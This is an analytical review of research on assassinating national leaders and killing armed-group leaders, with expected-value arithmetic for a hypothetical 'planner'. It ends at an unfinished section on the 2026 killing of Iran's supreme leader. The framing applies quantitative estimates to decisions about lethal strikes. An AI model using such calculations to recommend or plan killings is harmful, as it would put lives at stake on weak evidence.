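### Luck as an experiment

In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. The bomb would probably have killed him if he had stayed, but Germany's army, economy and politics would have been the same that evening either way. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Germany if he had died. But with enough attempts, researchers can compare countries whose leaders were killed with countries whose leaders survived.

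Jones and Olken, two economists, collected data on assassination attempts against the leaders of all countries from 1875 to 2004, defining the leader as the most powerful person in the country. They left out coups, in which a group kills the ruler to seize power. They found 298 attempts. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, by firing the gun or setting off the bomb, and the leader died in 59.

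The comparison covers only the 251 attempts in which the attacker used a weapon. It leaves out plots that the police broke up in advance, because a police force that is good at catching assassins may also be good at keeping a regime in power. Once an attacker has fired, small accidents can decide whether the leader lives. If luck alone separates the attempts that killed the leader from those that failed, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and any later difference between them is an effect of whether the leader died. The failed attempts then serve as a control group, like the placebo group in a drug trial.

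The assumption that luck decides which leaders die is partly testable, because if it holds, nothing about the country or the attack beforehand should predict the outcome. According to the NBER Digest's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a plain-language summary of an earlier version of the paper, the leader's survival was largely unrelated to the country's situation or the features of the attack, apart from the weapon used. Guns were the most common weapon and the most effective, while bombs were also common but seldom killed their target. Jones and Olken therefore adjust for the type of weapon.

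These checks cover only recorded differences between successful and failed attempts. For example, a gunman with a friend among the bodyguards is more likely to succeed than a stranger in the crowd, and the friend may belong to a faction that is ready to take over. With only 59 deaths, the checks could also miss a moderate imbalance between the groups. Still, the assumption that chance decides whether an attempt succeeds is far easier to believe than the assumption behind a before-and-after comparison, that assassins choose their moment at random.

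### What the leader's death changed

The clearest results concern political institutions. A country whose autocrat was killed in an attempt was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to happen by regular, institutional means. These differences were still visible a decade or more later. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect, perhaps because a democracy already has rules for replacing one.

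The results on war are weaker and differ with the scale of the fighting. An intense war here has at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and a moderate conflict has at least 25 but fewer than 1,000. Jones and Olken test each result twice, with a regression and with an exact test suited to small samples.

Intense wars were 25 percentage points less likely to continue after the leader died than after the leader survived. The p-values are 0.08 and 0.13, so if the death made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten. The smaller p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 53 points less likely to 3 points more likely. The effect is not statistically significant for the years after 1946 alone. The paper's abstract mentions an effect only on small-scale conflicts, and the NBER Digest qualifies the finding that assassinations hasten the end of big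 wars with "perhaps".

Killing a leader might plausibly help end a war, because a successor who did not start the war has less to fear from losing it. Prorok, who studied civil wars between 1980 and 2010, found that leaders who bear responsibility for a war are less likely to end it or make concessions, and more likely to take it to an extreme outcome. They have reason to keep fighting because they are more likely than other leaders to be punished if the war goes badly. For wars between states, a research summary on PoliSciData reports that a change of leader is more likely to end the fighting in autocracies than in democracies, and that the effect weakens as the war goes on. These findings concern changes of leader in general, however, and a successor to a murdered leader may feel less free to make peace.

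Moderate conflicts, by contrast, were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify if the leader died, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.13. So a planner that learned from intense wars that killing leaders brings peace might turn a border conflict with 200 deaths a year into a full-scale war by applying the same lesson there. But both estimates come from small groups of cases, and a researcher who looks separately at peace, moderate conflict and intense war has three chances to find an effect by accident.

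Among countries at peace, Jones and Olken found no significant difference between success and failure in the start of new wars. This is less reassuring than it sounds. New wars are rare, so a study with 59 deaths could overlook a real effect. The comparison would also miss any war that an attempt provokes whether or not it succeeds. If a foreign state fires a missile at a president's house, the country may well go to war over the missile, even if the president is out. Such wars would appear in both groups and cancel out. (Archduke Franz Ferdinand, whose murder led to the First World War, is no help here. He was the heir to the Austrian throne, not the ruler, so he falls outside the data.)

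### The average over hits and misses

Someone deciding whether to order an attempt doesn't get to choose success. Write h for the effect of a hit and m for the effect of a miss, each compared with making no attempt at all, and q for the chance of a hit. The ex ante effect is then

qh + (1 − q)m = m + q(h − m)

The hit-or-miss design estimates h − m, the gap between success and failure, but not m itself. In the break-even condition for the president's assassination, this gap corresponds to the denominator, F − S. Estimating the numerator, F − C, requires comparing a failed attempt with no attempt, and luck doesn't determine whether an attempt is made.

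About 25% of serious attempts succeed. If failures changed nothing, a 13-point gap in the chance of democratisation would shrink to an ex ante effect of about 3 points. But Jones and Olken find signs that failures push weakly the other way, possibly because an autocrat who survives can use the attempt as a reason to crack down on opponents. Suppose, to illustrate, that a hit raises the chance of democratisation by 10 points and a miss lowers it by 3. The gap is still 13 points, but the average attempt achieves

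0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.25

or a quarter of one point. Their own estimates lead to much the same place: on average, an attempt has almost no effect on democracy, or on whether a moderate conflict intensifies. Attempts make history more variable without moving it reliably in either direction.

Intense wars are the only case where the estimates leave an expected benefit from an attempt. About a quarter of attempts succeed, and an intense war is 25 percentage points less likely to continue after a success than after a failure. If failures have no effect of their own, an attempt would therefore make such a war about 6 points less likely to continue. But if a failed attempt made the war 6.25 points more likely to continue, and a successful one made it 18.75 points less likely, the gap would still be 25 points and the average effect would be zero.

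To separate the effect of a hit (h) from the effect of a miss (m), Jones and Olken had to compare countries that had an attempt with countries that did not, a difference that isn't down to chance in the way that hitting or missing can be. They used propensity-score matching, which estimates each country's risk of an attempt in a given year from recorded characteristics, then compares countries with similar risks that did and did not have one. The results suggest that successes matter much more than failures. But matching can only account for characteristics in the data. If assassins act on unrecorded rumours that the army is about to desert the ruler, the estimated effect of the attempt will include changes that the army would have brought about anyway. Jones and Olken regard this analysis as less conclusive than their comparison of hits with misses.

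The value of q also depends on which attempts are counted. Dividing the 59 deaths by the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon gives 24%, and dividing by all 298 attempts gives 20%. For a planner at the start of an operation, q should be lower than both figures, other things equal, because many plots collapse before anyone could record them as attempts.

### Putting the numbers into a planner

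Suppose an engineer tells a planner that an intense war will kill another 40,000 people if it continues for a year and nobody if it stops now. Lowering the chance that it continues by 6.25 percentage points would save an expected 2,500 lives. With the confidence interval above, the estimate ranges from 5,300 lives saved to 300 lost. That range reflects only chance error in the gap, and it assumes that failed attempts do no harm and that one attempt in four succeeds.

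It also assumes that "the war continues" and "40,000 people die" are the same event. Jones and Olken measured the status of wars, which can stay the same while the number of deaths changes enormously. A war whose toll falls from 100,000 to 2,000 a year is still classed as intense, while a conflict that goes from 900 deaths a year to 1,100 moves up a category. If an enraged successor doubled the rate of killing for six months and then made peace, that might count as a success in the data. The status of the war also excludes people whom a frightened regime executes in its prisons, since they do not die in battle.

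A war can also end in defeat for the side that killed the leader. In April 1996 Russia killed Dzhokhar Dudayev, the leader of Chechnya's war of independence. Pape (2026), a newspaper column by the political scientist Robert Pape, describes how Dudayev, who was very cautious and kept moving, refused an offer of talks from President Boris Yeltsin until the king of Morocco stepped in to help. The killing was precise, but four months later Chechen fighters retook their capital and Russia agreed to withdraw its army. A dataset of war endings would show peace within the year, even though a planner with orders to hold the province would have lost it.

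Another difficulty is that most of the assassins in the data did not belong to foreign armed forces, and a population may react very differently to a killing by a fellow citizen than to one by an enemy air force. *Strategic Sovereignty* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Wantchekon, 2026), for example, examines the reversal of protest against Iran's regime around the American and Israeli strikes. Military killings of foreign rulers have been too rare to study statistically. Just Security cites the journalist Ronen Bergman's count of more than 2,300 Israeli "targeted killing" operations, most of them against people who did not represent a state. Before 2026 Israel had never succeeded in killing a sitting head of state.

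### Air attacks and raids on enemy leaders

The main evidence on foreign attacks comes from case studies. Hosmer (2001), in *Operations Against Enemy Leaders*, a book from the research organisation RAND, examined some 24 cases from the Second World War onwards in which the United States or another power attacked an enemy leader or planned to. The cases include direct attacks, support for coups and rebellions, and invasions.

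Hosmer found that every American attempt to eliminate a senior enemy leader by direct attack had failed, except the shooting down of Admiral Yamamoto's aircraft in 1943. Yamamoto commanded a fleet, so no attempt on a national leader had succeeded. Fidel Castro, Muammar Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Slobodan Milosevic all survived. Their guards kept attackers away and kept their whereabouts secret, and the leaders moved to bunkers or houses in residential areas when they felt threatened. The United States also limited its own means of attack for legal, political and humanitarian reasons. A planner that took its q from this record would set it close to zero, and even a 25-point gap would then be worth almost nothing.

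Attempts that missed still did harm. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Pape calls the 1986 raid on Libya the first major precision air attack. American aircraft bombed Gaddafi's tent and missed him but, by Pape's account, killed his daughter.

Pape is the best-known critic of bombing leaders. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) examines when military pressure makes a government give way. The research for the book covered every strategic air campaign by the United States and other countries, according to Pape (2022) in *Hammer and Anvil*. The book describes four kinds of air strategy: punishment hurts civilians, risk raises the pain gradually, denial attacks the enemy's ability to win on the battlefield, and decapitation targets leaders and their communications. It concludes that eliminating enemy leaders in bombing campaigns between states "has never been effective", as quoted by the political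 scientist Patrick Johnston. In a 1997 assessment quoted by the blogger brucemillerca in *Decapitation strikes*, Pape wrote that the attempt to decapitate Iraq's leadership in the opening days of the 1991 Gulf War "failed completely".

Critics found Pape's four categories too mechanistic, as War on the Rocks recounts. Bombing a headquarters may both kill a leader and cut off orders to the troops, which makes it decapitation and denial at once. A more basic problem with the verdict, for a planner, is that Saddam Hussein survived in 1991. A campaign that never kills its target shows that leaders are hard to hit, but very little about what would follow if one died. Pape also judges success by whether the enemy concedes, not by how many people die.

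If the old problem was aim, better weapons may have partly solved it. Al Majalla's *State assassinations* lists the Israeli killings of Hezbollah's leader Hassan Nasrallah in 2024 and of Iran's supreme leader in 2026, but also an air attack on Hamas leaders in Qatar in September 2025 that Khaled Mashal survived. The list covers famous cases rather than every attempt, so it gives no success rate, and most of the targets led armed groups. Still, a planner could reasonably set q well above 25% for a state with good intelligence and control of the air. At 80%, a 25-point gap would give an ex ante effect of 20 points, again if failures did no harm. Better aim raises q, but it is not evidence that h − m is the same for a missile as for a lone gunman. Pape's objection has shifted accordingly. In 2026 he wrote that decapitation in nationalist conflicts "often works tactically — and fails strategically."

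Hosmer gives reasons why a hit may achieve little. Many enemy states have a collective leadership, or capable deputies who are as determined to fight on as the dead leader. A killing can also remove the one person able to stop the war. During the Second World War some American planners proposed bombing the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. Hosmer argues that if the bombs had killed Emperor Hirohito, Japan might have surrendered much later, after many more American deaths. Killing one of Prorok's guilty leaders might therefore shorten a war, while killing a ruler like Hirohito might prolong it. To tell which sort of ruler it faced, a planner would have to judge that person's authority and intentions, and averages over past wars give little help with that.

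Some attacks strengthened the enemy. In July 1993 American helicopters fired on leaders of the Somali National Alliance in Mogadishu. Support for its head, Mohamed Farah Aideed, rose sharply, and Hosmer thinks the attack gave Somalis a new motive to kill American soldiers. France's hijacking of the Algerian rebel leader Ahmed Ben Bella, which killed nobody, made his movement and its foreign backers more militant.

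Fear of assassination also did not seem to change rulers' behaviour, so killing a few leaders may not deter others from starting wars. Castro, Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein continued the policies that had made them targets, even after apparently narrow escapes. Hosmer suggests that they trusted their security, feared looking weak to the people who kept them in power, or in some cases were willing to die for the cause. His cases cannot show whether fear deters other rulers, because a study of attacks would miss any ruler who quietly dropped a plan to avoid being assassinated.

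Invasion did better in Hosmer's comparison. American forces removed hostile regimes in Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994, dissolved the security services and promoted elections. These cases give only limited support for choosing invasion, the seemingly more lawful option, over assassination, because all three countries are small and Hosmer finished the research in March 2001, before the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. An invasion can break the UN Charter just as an assassination can. Hosmer judged operations by whether they changed the enemy's policy, so his ranking could be right even if the invasions killed more people.

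### When a foreign state removes a government

Killing a ruler is one way to impose a new government on another country, a wider practice that scholars call foreign-imposed regime change. Statistical studies of this practice cover a longer period afterwards than the studies of bombing do, and the main outcome they measure is civil war.

*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) examines all the cases of foreign-imposed regime change from the past two centuries. It finds that regime change made civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and did not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* reports that more than 40% of states that go through a foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. It gives the example of Hungary in 1919, where a Romanian invasion drove out Béla Kun's Communist government.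 Under Kun's successor, Miklós Horthy, a "White Terror" killed roughly 5,000 people.

Some of the civil wars behind the 40% rate would have happened without regime change, because outsiders often intervene in countries that are already unstable. Removing only the leader may also be less dangerous than replacing the whole system. In *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, Peic and Reiter found that when an imposed change led to civil war, it had almost always come with a war between states, which weakens the government's capacity to control its territory, and had altered the country's institutions as well as its leadership. According to E-International Relations, their work implies that civil war is eight times more likely after regime change that follows an interstate war.

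This evidence partly supports and partly counts against killing a president. If the countries are already at war, a strike that removes one person and leaves the ministries, courts and army in place meets only one of the two conditions. By that reasoning, it should be less likely to cause a civil war than an invasion that dismantles the state. But if the president's death brings down the constitution, the second condition is also met, whatever the attacker intended. A lawful campaign to retake a province need not change the enemy's government at all, and then it carries neither of these risks.

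Little evidence supports the hope that a foreign strike would at least bring democracy. In an article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten report that removing an individual leader without a deeper effort to build new institutions rarely leads to democracy, though it seems to take little effort. The weak, poor states that make tempting targets are the least likely to democratise. Jones and Olken found the opposite tendency after assassinations of autocrats. The two results could both hold if the outcome depends on who removes the leader, since a foreign government may prefer an obedient successor to an elected one. Anyone who applied the 13-point figure to a missile strike would have to explain why this difference did not matter.

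Much of the regime-change research also leaves out failed attempts, a weakness that the hit-or-miss design was built to handle. A review for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, notes that this omission can distort the results, and cites American support for the Nicaraguan contras and Angola's UNITA rebels as examples of attempts that did not overthrow their targets. The 40% figure describes what happens after an intervention succeeds, so a government deciding whether to intervene would need to add the toll of failed attempts.

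The effect of a successful assassination depends heavily on who takes over. *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (2015), a report from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found heads of state most vulnerable in authoritarian countries where the leader holds great power and there is no settled process for choosing a successor. Assassination is also most likely to produce political change in those countries. If a vice-president would take over, a planner can study that person's record and roughly estimate how the war would go afterwards. If five generals might each claim the presidency, the killing could change far more, and the planner's estimate of deaths after a success would be an average of the outcomes under each general.

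## Killings of armed-group leaders: evidence across campaigns

Enemies rarely kill rulers, but insurgent and terrorist groups lose leaders often, so researchers have many more cases to compare. The law is also usually simpler, because a rebel commander who directs attacks in an armed conflict is normally a lawful target. A planner could therefore recommend killing him without recommending a forbidden act, as long as the harm to bystanders would not be excessive. It is harder to establish whether the killing would save lives. One well-known study found that groups that had lost a leader were less likely to collapse, while another found that they were several times more likely to end.

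Most of this research combines captures with killings and calls both decapitation. Very little of it counts deaths.

### Whether the group survives

In 2009, the political scientist Jenna Jordan made an influential case against the tactic. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, Jordan examined 298 incidents, from 1945 onwards, in which the leader of a terrorist organisation was targeted. Jordan counted an incident as a success if the group collapsed within two years. Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70% of the groups that had not lost a leader collapsed, a higher rate than among groups whose leaders had been targeted. Jordan also warned that surviving groups may become more lethal as younger and more radical leaders take over.

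Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, reached the opposite conclusion. The study covers 207 terrorist groups in 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008, and 204 occasions on which they lost a leader to death or capture. It uses survival analysis to estimate how much losing a leader changes the chance that a group still active will end in a given year. Groups that had lost a leader were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on whether Price assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

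The raw counts show a much smaller difference, but they are misleading. By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader no longer existed (71%), compared with 44 of the other 76 (58%). The longer a group lasts, the more time it has to lose a leader, so many short-lived groups end up among those that never lost one. This makes losing a leader look harmless or even beneficial to the group. Survival analysis deals with this by comparing groups of the same age. Jordan's 70% is also a raw count, so it may partly reflect the same problem.

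Price also found that the effect fades as groups get older. If t is the group's age in years, the loss of a leader multiplies its risk of ending by

exp(2.17 − 0.073t)

which is 8.8 at the very start, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price concludes that there may be no effect at all by about twenty years, since few groups last that long and the estimates for old groups are uncertain.

These ratios are easy to misread as probabilities. The groups lasted an estimated 16 years on average, which implies that about 6% of them would end in a typical year. Quadrupling that risk gives a little over 20%, so nearly four groups in five would still survive the year. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, notes that in Price's data only about 30% of groups ended within two years of losing a leader. A group that ends ten years after the loss may well have ended for another reason.

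Price replies that two years is too strict a test, because hardly anyone expects a single killing to destroy a group quickly. A policy brief on the study, the Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, compares decapitation to chemotherapy, which can make patients worse before it makes them better. A planner would need to know how much worse things get and for how long. Price's data don't show this, because they record when each group ended but not how many people it killed.

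Losing a leader in other ways also shortened a group's life. The data include 95 cases in which leaders resigned, died of natural causes or in accidents, lost their position in an internal dispute, or accepted a ceasefire and entered politics. The vacancy itself, rather than the violence, may therefore weaken a group. The ceasefire cases make this result less clear, though, because a group whose leader has made peace is already close to ending.

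### Which groups are easiest to break

Price attributes the effect to terrorist groups being violent, secretive and held together by values. Violent groups often depend on a charismatic leader. Secretive groups avoid writing things down, so a successor has few records to work from. A group that offers a cause instead of a salary needs a leader who can inspire people, which is a rarer skill than running a business.

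By the same reasoning, killing the head of a drug cartel should achieve little, because the money will always attract another candidate. Price cites a leaked 2010 American customs report on smuggling across the southwest border, which concluded that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. The cocaine industry also carried on after a joint American and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. According to the Belfer Center brief, removing kingpins has often led to more drugs, more cartels and more violence. None of this is strong evidence about deaths, because the quantity of drugs crossing a border doesn't measure how many people died over them, and violence may have been rising before the kingpin was removed. But it is a reason for caution about applying Price's ratios to every armed organisation, or to a president, whose state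 has ministries, salaries and a line of succession.

Jordan disputes Price's theory, arguing that many terrorist groups also have features of formal organisations. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept records and developed a bureaucracy despite the risk to its security, and some groups pay their members. If every terrorist group were as fragile as the theory implies, it would be hard to explain why so many survive.

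Jordan's 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, tries to explain why some armed groups survive the loss of their leaders. It covers more than 1,000 removals of leaders, at various ranks, from 180 groups, according to *No Silver Bullets*, Tankel's introduction to a roundtable on the book. It attributes groups' resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that does not depend on one person. Craig Whiteside, a specialist on Islamic State who contributed to the roundtable, gives an example in which a killing helped the group. In June 2006 American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Zarqawi was a controversial foreigner, and his successor was an Iraqi with a low profile and better religious credentials. The group then standardised its rules of succession and began turning itself into Islamic State.

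A planner could look for these features before recommending a strike. But it couldn't tell from them how many people would die, and the features may conflict. Zarqawi's group was only a few years old, which made it an ideal target by Price's estimates.

### Whether the government wins

*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) applied the hit-or-miss design to insurgencies. The data cover 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, with 118 attempts to kill or capture the most powerful figure in a rebel group, of which 46 succeeded. Some attempts did fail by chance. In 1916, American agents got into the camp of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his coffee. He drank at least half of it but was only slightly ill.

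A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one (95% confidence interval about 12 to 43 points). The government was 32 points more likely to win. This is much stronger evidence than Jones and Olken found for national leaders and wars.

Johnston also used matching to estimate the effects of success and failure separately. Success raised the chance that the campaign ended by 28 points. Failure lowered it by 3 points at most, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With a success rate of 39%, the ex ante effect of an attempt is therefore about

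0.39 × 28 − 0.61 × 3 = 9

percentage points. In an average year, a campaign had a 9% chance of ending, so on these figures an attempt would roughly double it.

The estimate is reliable only if luck decides which attempts succeed, which is less plausible for rebel leaders than for rulers shot at by lone gunmen. About a third of the attempts took place in combat, where an army is more likely to catch the enemy's leader if it has already overrun the enemy's bases. Johnston checked whether successes and failures happened in similar places by comparing democracy, wealth, population, army size, elevation and distance from the capital, but none of these measures which side was winning. One of the successes was the killing of Jonas Savimbi, leader of the Angolan rebel group UNITA, by government troops in February 2002. The war ended within weeks, possibly because of his death, but UNITA had been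 losing ground for years, and the army may have reached him because the war was nearly over.

Johnston found a larger effect in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years (46 points) than in shorter ones (28 points), and suggests that losing a leader can break the morale of tired fighters. Price and Jordan, by contrast, both found that older groups cope better with the loss. Johnston had only 27 observations from long campaigns, and Jordan suspects that dividing these campaigns more finely by length would change the pattern, because the effect drops at around twenty years in the other two studies.

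Even if the estimates are right, victory is a poor measure of lives saved. A government can win by killing everyone in the rebel province, and that would count as a success in the data. Whether a campaign ended is a somewhat better measure, because Johnston counts a campaign as over once violence falls below a minimum level. But neither this measure nor the status of wars in Jones and Olken's data shows how many people died.

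### Attacks and deaths

Johnston also looked at violence directly, so the study is closer than the others to what a planner needs. In the simplest model, recorded deaths were about 54% lower after a success than after a failure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reduction was 86% after adjusting for the region and the method of attack, and 81% after also adjusting for the previous year's deaths, and both results were significant. The number of attacks showed no clear difference in the simplest model and was 52% and 81% lower in the fuller ones. These estimates rest on about 100 observations and change a lot with the choice of controls, so they should not settle a close decision.

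The death counts are also uncertain. Johnston describes the measure in one place as including government, civilian and insurgent deaths, and in another as the number of people the insurgents killed. The figures come from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks by non-state groups compiled largely from news reports, so they mostly leave out people killed by the army. The average is 66 deaths per campaign per year. At that rate, it would have taken more than 450 years to reach the nearly 30,000 people who had died in the Kurdish insurgency in Turkey by early 1999.

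Whiteside found an even larger gap when checking Jordan's book, which uses the same database. The book attributes five attacks in 2006 to al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group issued 1,104 statements that year and claimed at least one attack in over 90% of them. Such gaps matter mainly if they change after a leader's death. A group in disarray may stop claiming its attacks, and its recorded violence would then fall even if it killed as many people as before.

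Price avoided counting attacks or deaths because the database attributes 36% of its attacks to unknown groups, and an earlier study of how lethal different groups were could account for only slightly more than half of all deaths.

A later study, Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020), used the same hit-or-miss method to compare American drone strikes in Pakistan that killed the targeted terrorist leader with strikes that missed. Rigterink identified 137 strikes aimed at an individual leader from accounts of about 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015, according to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, ranging from 48% to 70% in those months.

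One possible reason is that leaders restrain their followers as well as direct them. A commander may hold back an attack that would anger local people or invite a bigger response, and his followers may carry it out after he dies. The political scientist Max Abrahms says in Newswav's *Israel has killed 2 Hamas military leaders this month* (2026) that violence against civilians rises sharply after targeted killings in data from Afghanistan, Pakistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories. Some attacks are revenge. After the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker, four bus bombings killed more than fifty people, and Jordan cites an account that attributes them directly to his death.

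*Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) uses captured al-Qaeda documents to study the campaign in Pakistan, and finds that the strikes damaged the organisation's capabilities, though less than the campaign's admirers believed and only late in the campaign. This is compatible with an increase in attacks, since small attacks need less skill and planning than large ones. Johnston cites a similar pattern in Israel, where Daniel Byman observed that targeted killings made Hamas's attacks less lethal but more frequent. Judging such a policy by either measure alone could mislead a planner, so it needs to multiply the number of attacks by the deaths per attack. If attacks rise by 60% and each kills half as many people, the group kills 20% fewer people in total.

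The effects may also reach beyond the group that loses its leader. Yasutaka Tominaga combined Price's data on leaders with the Global Terrorism Database to study how other groups responded. According to PoliSciData's summary, *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others*, other groups carried out fewer operations after a capture, especially if they were allies of the targeted group. Killings had no such effect, although the summary's title suggests they did. Tominaga argues that removing a leader shows other groups how capable and determined a state is, and that killing from a distance may show this less than a capture does because it involves less risk.

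In *Successful for whom?*, Fisher and Becker (2025) compared worldwide deaths from terrorism before and after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. Deaths rose in many countries, including some where they had been falling, but not in all. This is one of the few studies to count deaths, and its result is evidence against the idea that killing a famous leader frightens terrorists everywhere. But the study covers one event, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effects of the raid from those of Syria's civil war, which began the same year.

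### Capturing a leader instead of killing him

A successful capture may kill nobody, so a planner that minimises deaths should consider captures. But Johnston's results favour killing. After a leader was killed, the campaign was 38 percentage points more likely to end that year, and the government was 37 points more likely to win. For captures, the figures were 3 and 7 points, neither statistically significant. Price found that both methods shortened the time groups survived, but could not distinguish their effects. Only Tominaga's study, which examined the behaviour of other groups, favours capture.

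These results are less contradictory than they look. Johnston had far fewer attempts at capture than at killing, and the confidence interval for the effect of capture on the chance that a campaign ends runs from about −16 to +21 percentage points. Captures could therefore be quite useful or somewhat harmful. Captures and killings can also occur in different kinds of war. Police usually arrest people in places the state already controls, while some governments can reach a leader only with a missile.

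A captured leader can also still act. *Leadership decapitation in civil war* (Erdoğdu 2025) examines Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whom Turkish agents seized in Kenya in February 1999. Researchers often cite his capture as a success because the PKK declared a ceasefire afterwards, and Johnston's list of removals includes him. Erdoğdu agrees that the capture helped at first but argues that it later made the conflict harder to end.

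The argument is that an imprisoned leader wants concessions from the state, but the state doesn't know whether his followers still obey him, and he may not know either. He can test this by ordering something they dislike, such as a ceasefire. If they comply, he has shown that he is worth negotiating with. If the order splits the group, the loss of trained fighters weakens his bargaining position and gives him more reason to settle. Either way, the state has an opportunity to end the war. But if the state refuses to negotiate, the leader's only remaining leverage is violence, so he has a reason to side with the hardliners and order an escalation. His capture also increases the number of people who can block a deal, because he and the commanders still at large may want different things.

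This is a single case that Erdoğdu chose for its importance, and the theory comes from the same events it explains, so it cannot show how often arrests work out this way. It does suggest that some rebel leaders can order their side to stop fighting, as Hosmer noted of Hirohito, and that they can do so even from prison. Shortly before Erdoğdu wrote, a quarter of a century after Öcalan's arrest, a senior Turkish politician urged Öcalan to announce the dissolution of the PKK in exchange for release. If Turkey had killed Öcalan in 1999, that option would not have existed. The planner's estimate of deaths after a killing should include the chance that the killing prevents a settlement, but nobody has measured that chance.

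### When leaders become targets and when the counting stops

The course of a war affects when governments hunt leaders, which can bias estimates of how well the tactic works. An army that is winning gains territory and informers, which help it find the enemy's commanders. Removals then come just before victories that were already on the way, so the tactic looks more effective than it is. A government that is losing may also turn to killing leaders because nothing else has worked. Johnston suspects that this drove the growth of the American campaign in Pakistan. Violence may then keep rising after the strikes for the same reasons as before, which hides any benefit they had.

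Comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones removes much of this distortion. Price and Jordan instead compare groups that lost a leader with groups that did not, which leaves more of it in. Rich states, for example, may be better both at catching leaders and at breaking up groups by other means. Price adjusts for this with national income per head, but admits that it is an imperfect measure of a state's ability to fight terrorism.

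The studies also cover different organisations. Price mostly left out groups that had carried out fewer than four attacks or had never killed anyone. Johnston included guerrilla movements whether or not they attacked civilians. Both considered only top leaders, although governments also target many middle-ranking ones. Jordan thinks this focus could bias the results towards success, especially in insurgencies, where the top leader may matter most. Jordan adds that the period after 2003, which Johnston's campaigns leave out, includes many removals that did not destroy the group or even weaken it much.

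The studies also cover different periods after the killing. Johnston looked at the year of the attempt, Rigterink at six months, Jordan at two years and Price at the rest of the group's life. Suppose a group kills 20 people a month. After its leader is killed, it carries out 60% more attacks for three months, each as deadly as before, which adds 36 deaths. If the killing also makes the group end two months earlier, it prevents 40 deaths, for a net reduction of four. A six-month study would record only the extra attacks, while a study of how long groups last would record only the earlier end.

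So Price and Rigterink could both be right, and killing a leader could still save lives on balance. The evidence for the rise in attacks is stronger, though, because it rests on luck over a short period, while the evidence for a shorter life depends on having adjusted for everything else that ends groups. A group's end also saves lives only if its members stop killing. Price treats a group as finished once two years have passed without an attack. If its members have gone on to found a new organisation, the old group's death may have saved nobody. (Price does allow for groups that join an umbrella organisation, which count as surviving for as long as the umbrella does.)

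### How far the results can stand in for total deaths

A planner told to minimise deaths needs one estimate from this research, the expected effect on total deaths of an attempt to kill a leader, whether or not it succeeds. That total includes fighters on both sides, the group's victims, bystanders killed in the strike, people whom other groups kill in response, and anyone the government kills after it wins. Jordan notes that a missed strike can kill civilians and give their relatives a motive for revenge. Political Science Now explains that Rigterink deliberately set aside civilian casualties from drones to isolate the effect of losing a leader.

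No study here measures that total. An engineer could try to estimate it by combining the chance that a war ends from one study, the rise in attacks from another and the toll of the strikes from military records. This would assume that all these figures apply to the same killing, even though they cover different groups and decades and use different definitions. The table shows what each study can contribute.

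| Study | What it measured | What it found | Use for estimating total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 article, as told in Wilson Quarterly | Whether the group collapsed | Collapse was less common among groups whose leaders had been targets | Poor: a surviving group may kill more people or fewer |
| Jordan's 2019 book, as told in Tankel | Survival of groups and their attacks | Often ineffective, and sometimes helps the group | Poor for numbers, since attack counts for a key case are far too low; useful for judging which groups will survive |
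| Price | How long the group lasted | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, less for older groups | Partial: also needs the rate of killing before and after |
| Johnston, on outcomes | End of the campaign and government victory | Up 27 and 32 percentage points after a success, compared with a failure | Partial for the end of a campaign; poor for victory |
| Johnston, on violence | Recorded deaths in each campaign year | 54% to 86% lower, significant only with added controls | Closest to the total, but misses most deaths at the army's hands and many others |
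| Rigterink | Attacks in the six months after a strike | Up 48% to 70% in three of the months | Good for short-term retaliation if deaths per attack are known; nothing on the long term |
| Tominaga, as told in PoliSciData | Operations by other groups | Fewer after captures, no reduction after killings | Partial: covers an effect that the other studies omit, but not in deaths |
| Fisher and Becker | Deaths from terrorism, by country | Rose in many countries after bin Laden's death | Counts deaths, but for one killing and with no comparison group |
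| Erdoğdu | Negotiations after one arrest | Helped at first, then hindered | No estimate of deaths; a reason to keep counting for decades |

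## The killing of Iran's leaders in 2026: one case examined

The large studies contain almost no cases like the missile strike in the opening example, in which one state's armed forces kill another state's leader. On 28 February 2026, the first day of an American and Israeli war against Iran, Israeli aircraft killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The attack also hit much of the military command. In early December the war was in its tenth month.

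### From the first strikes to talk of more

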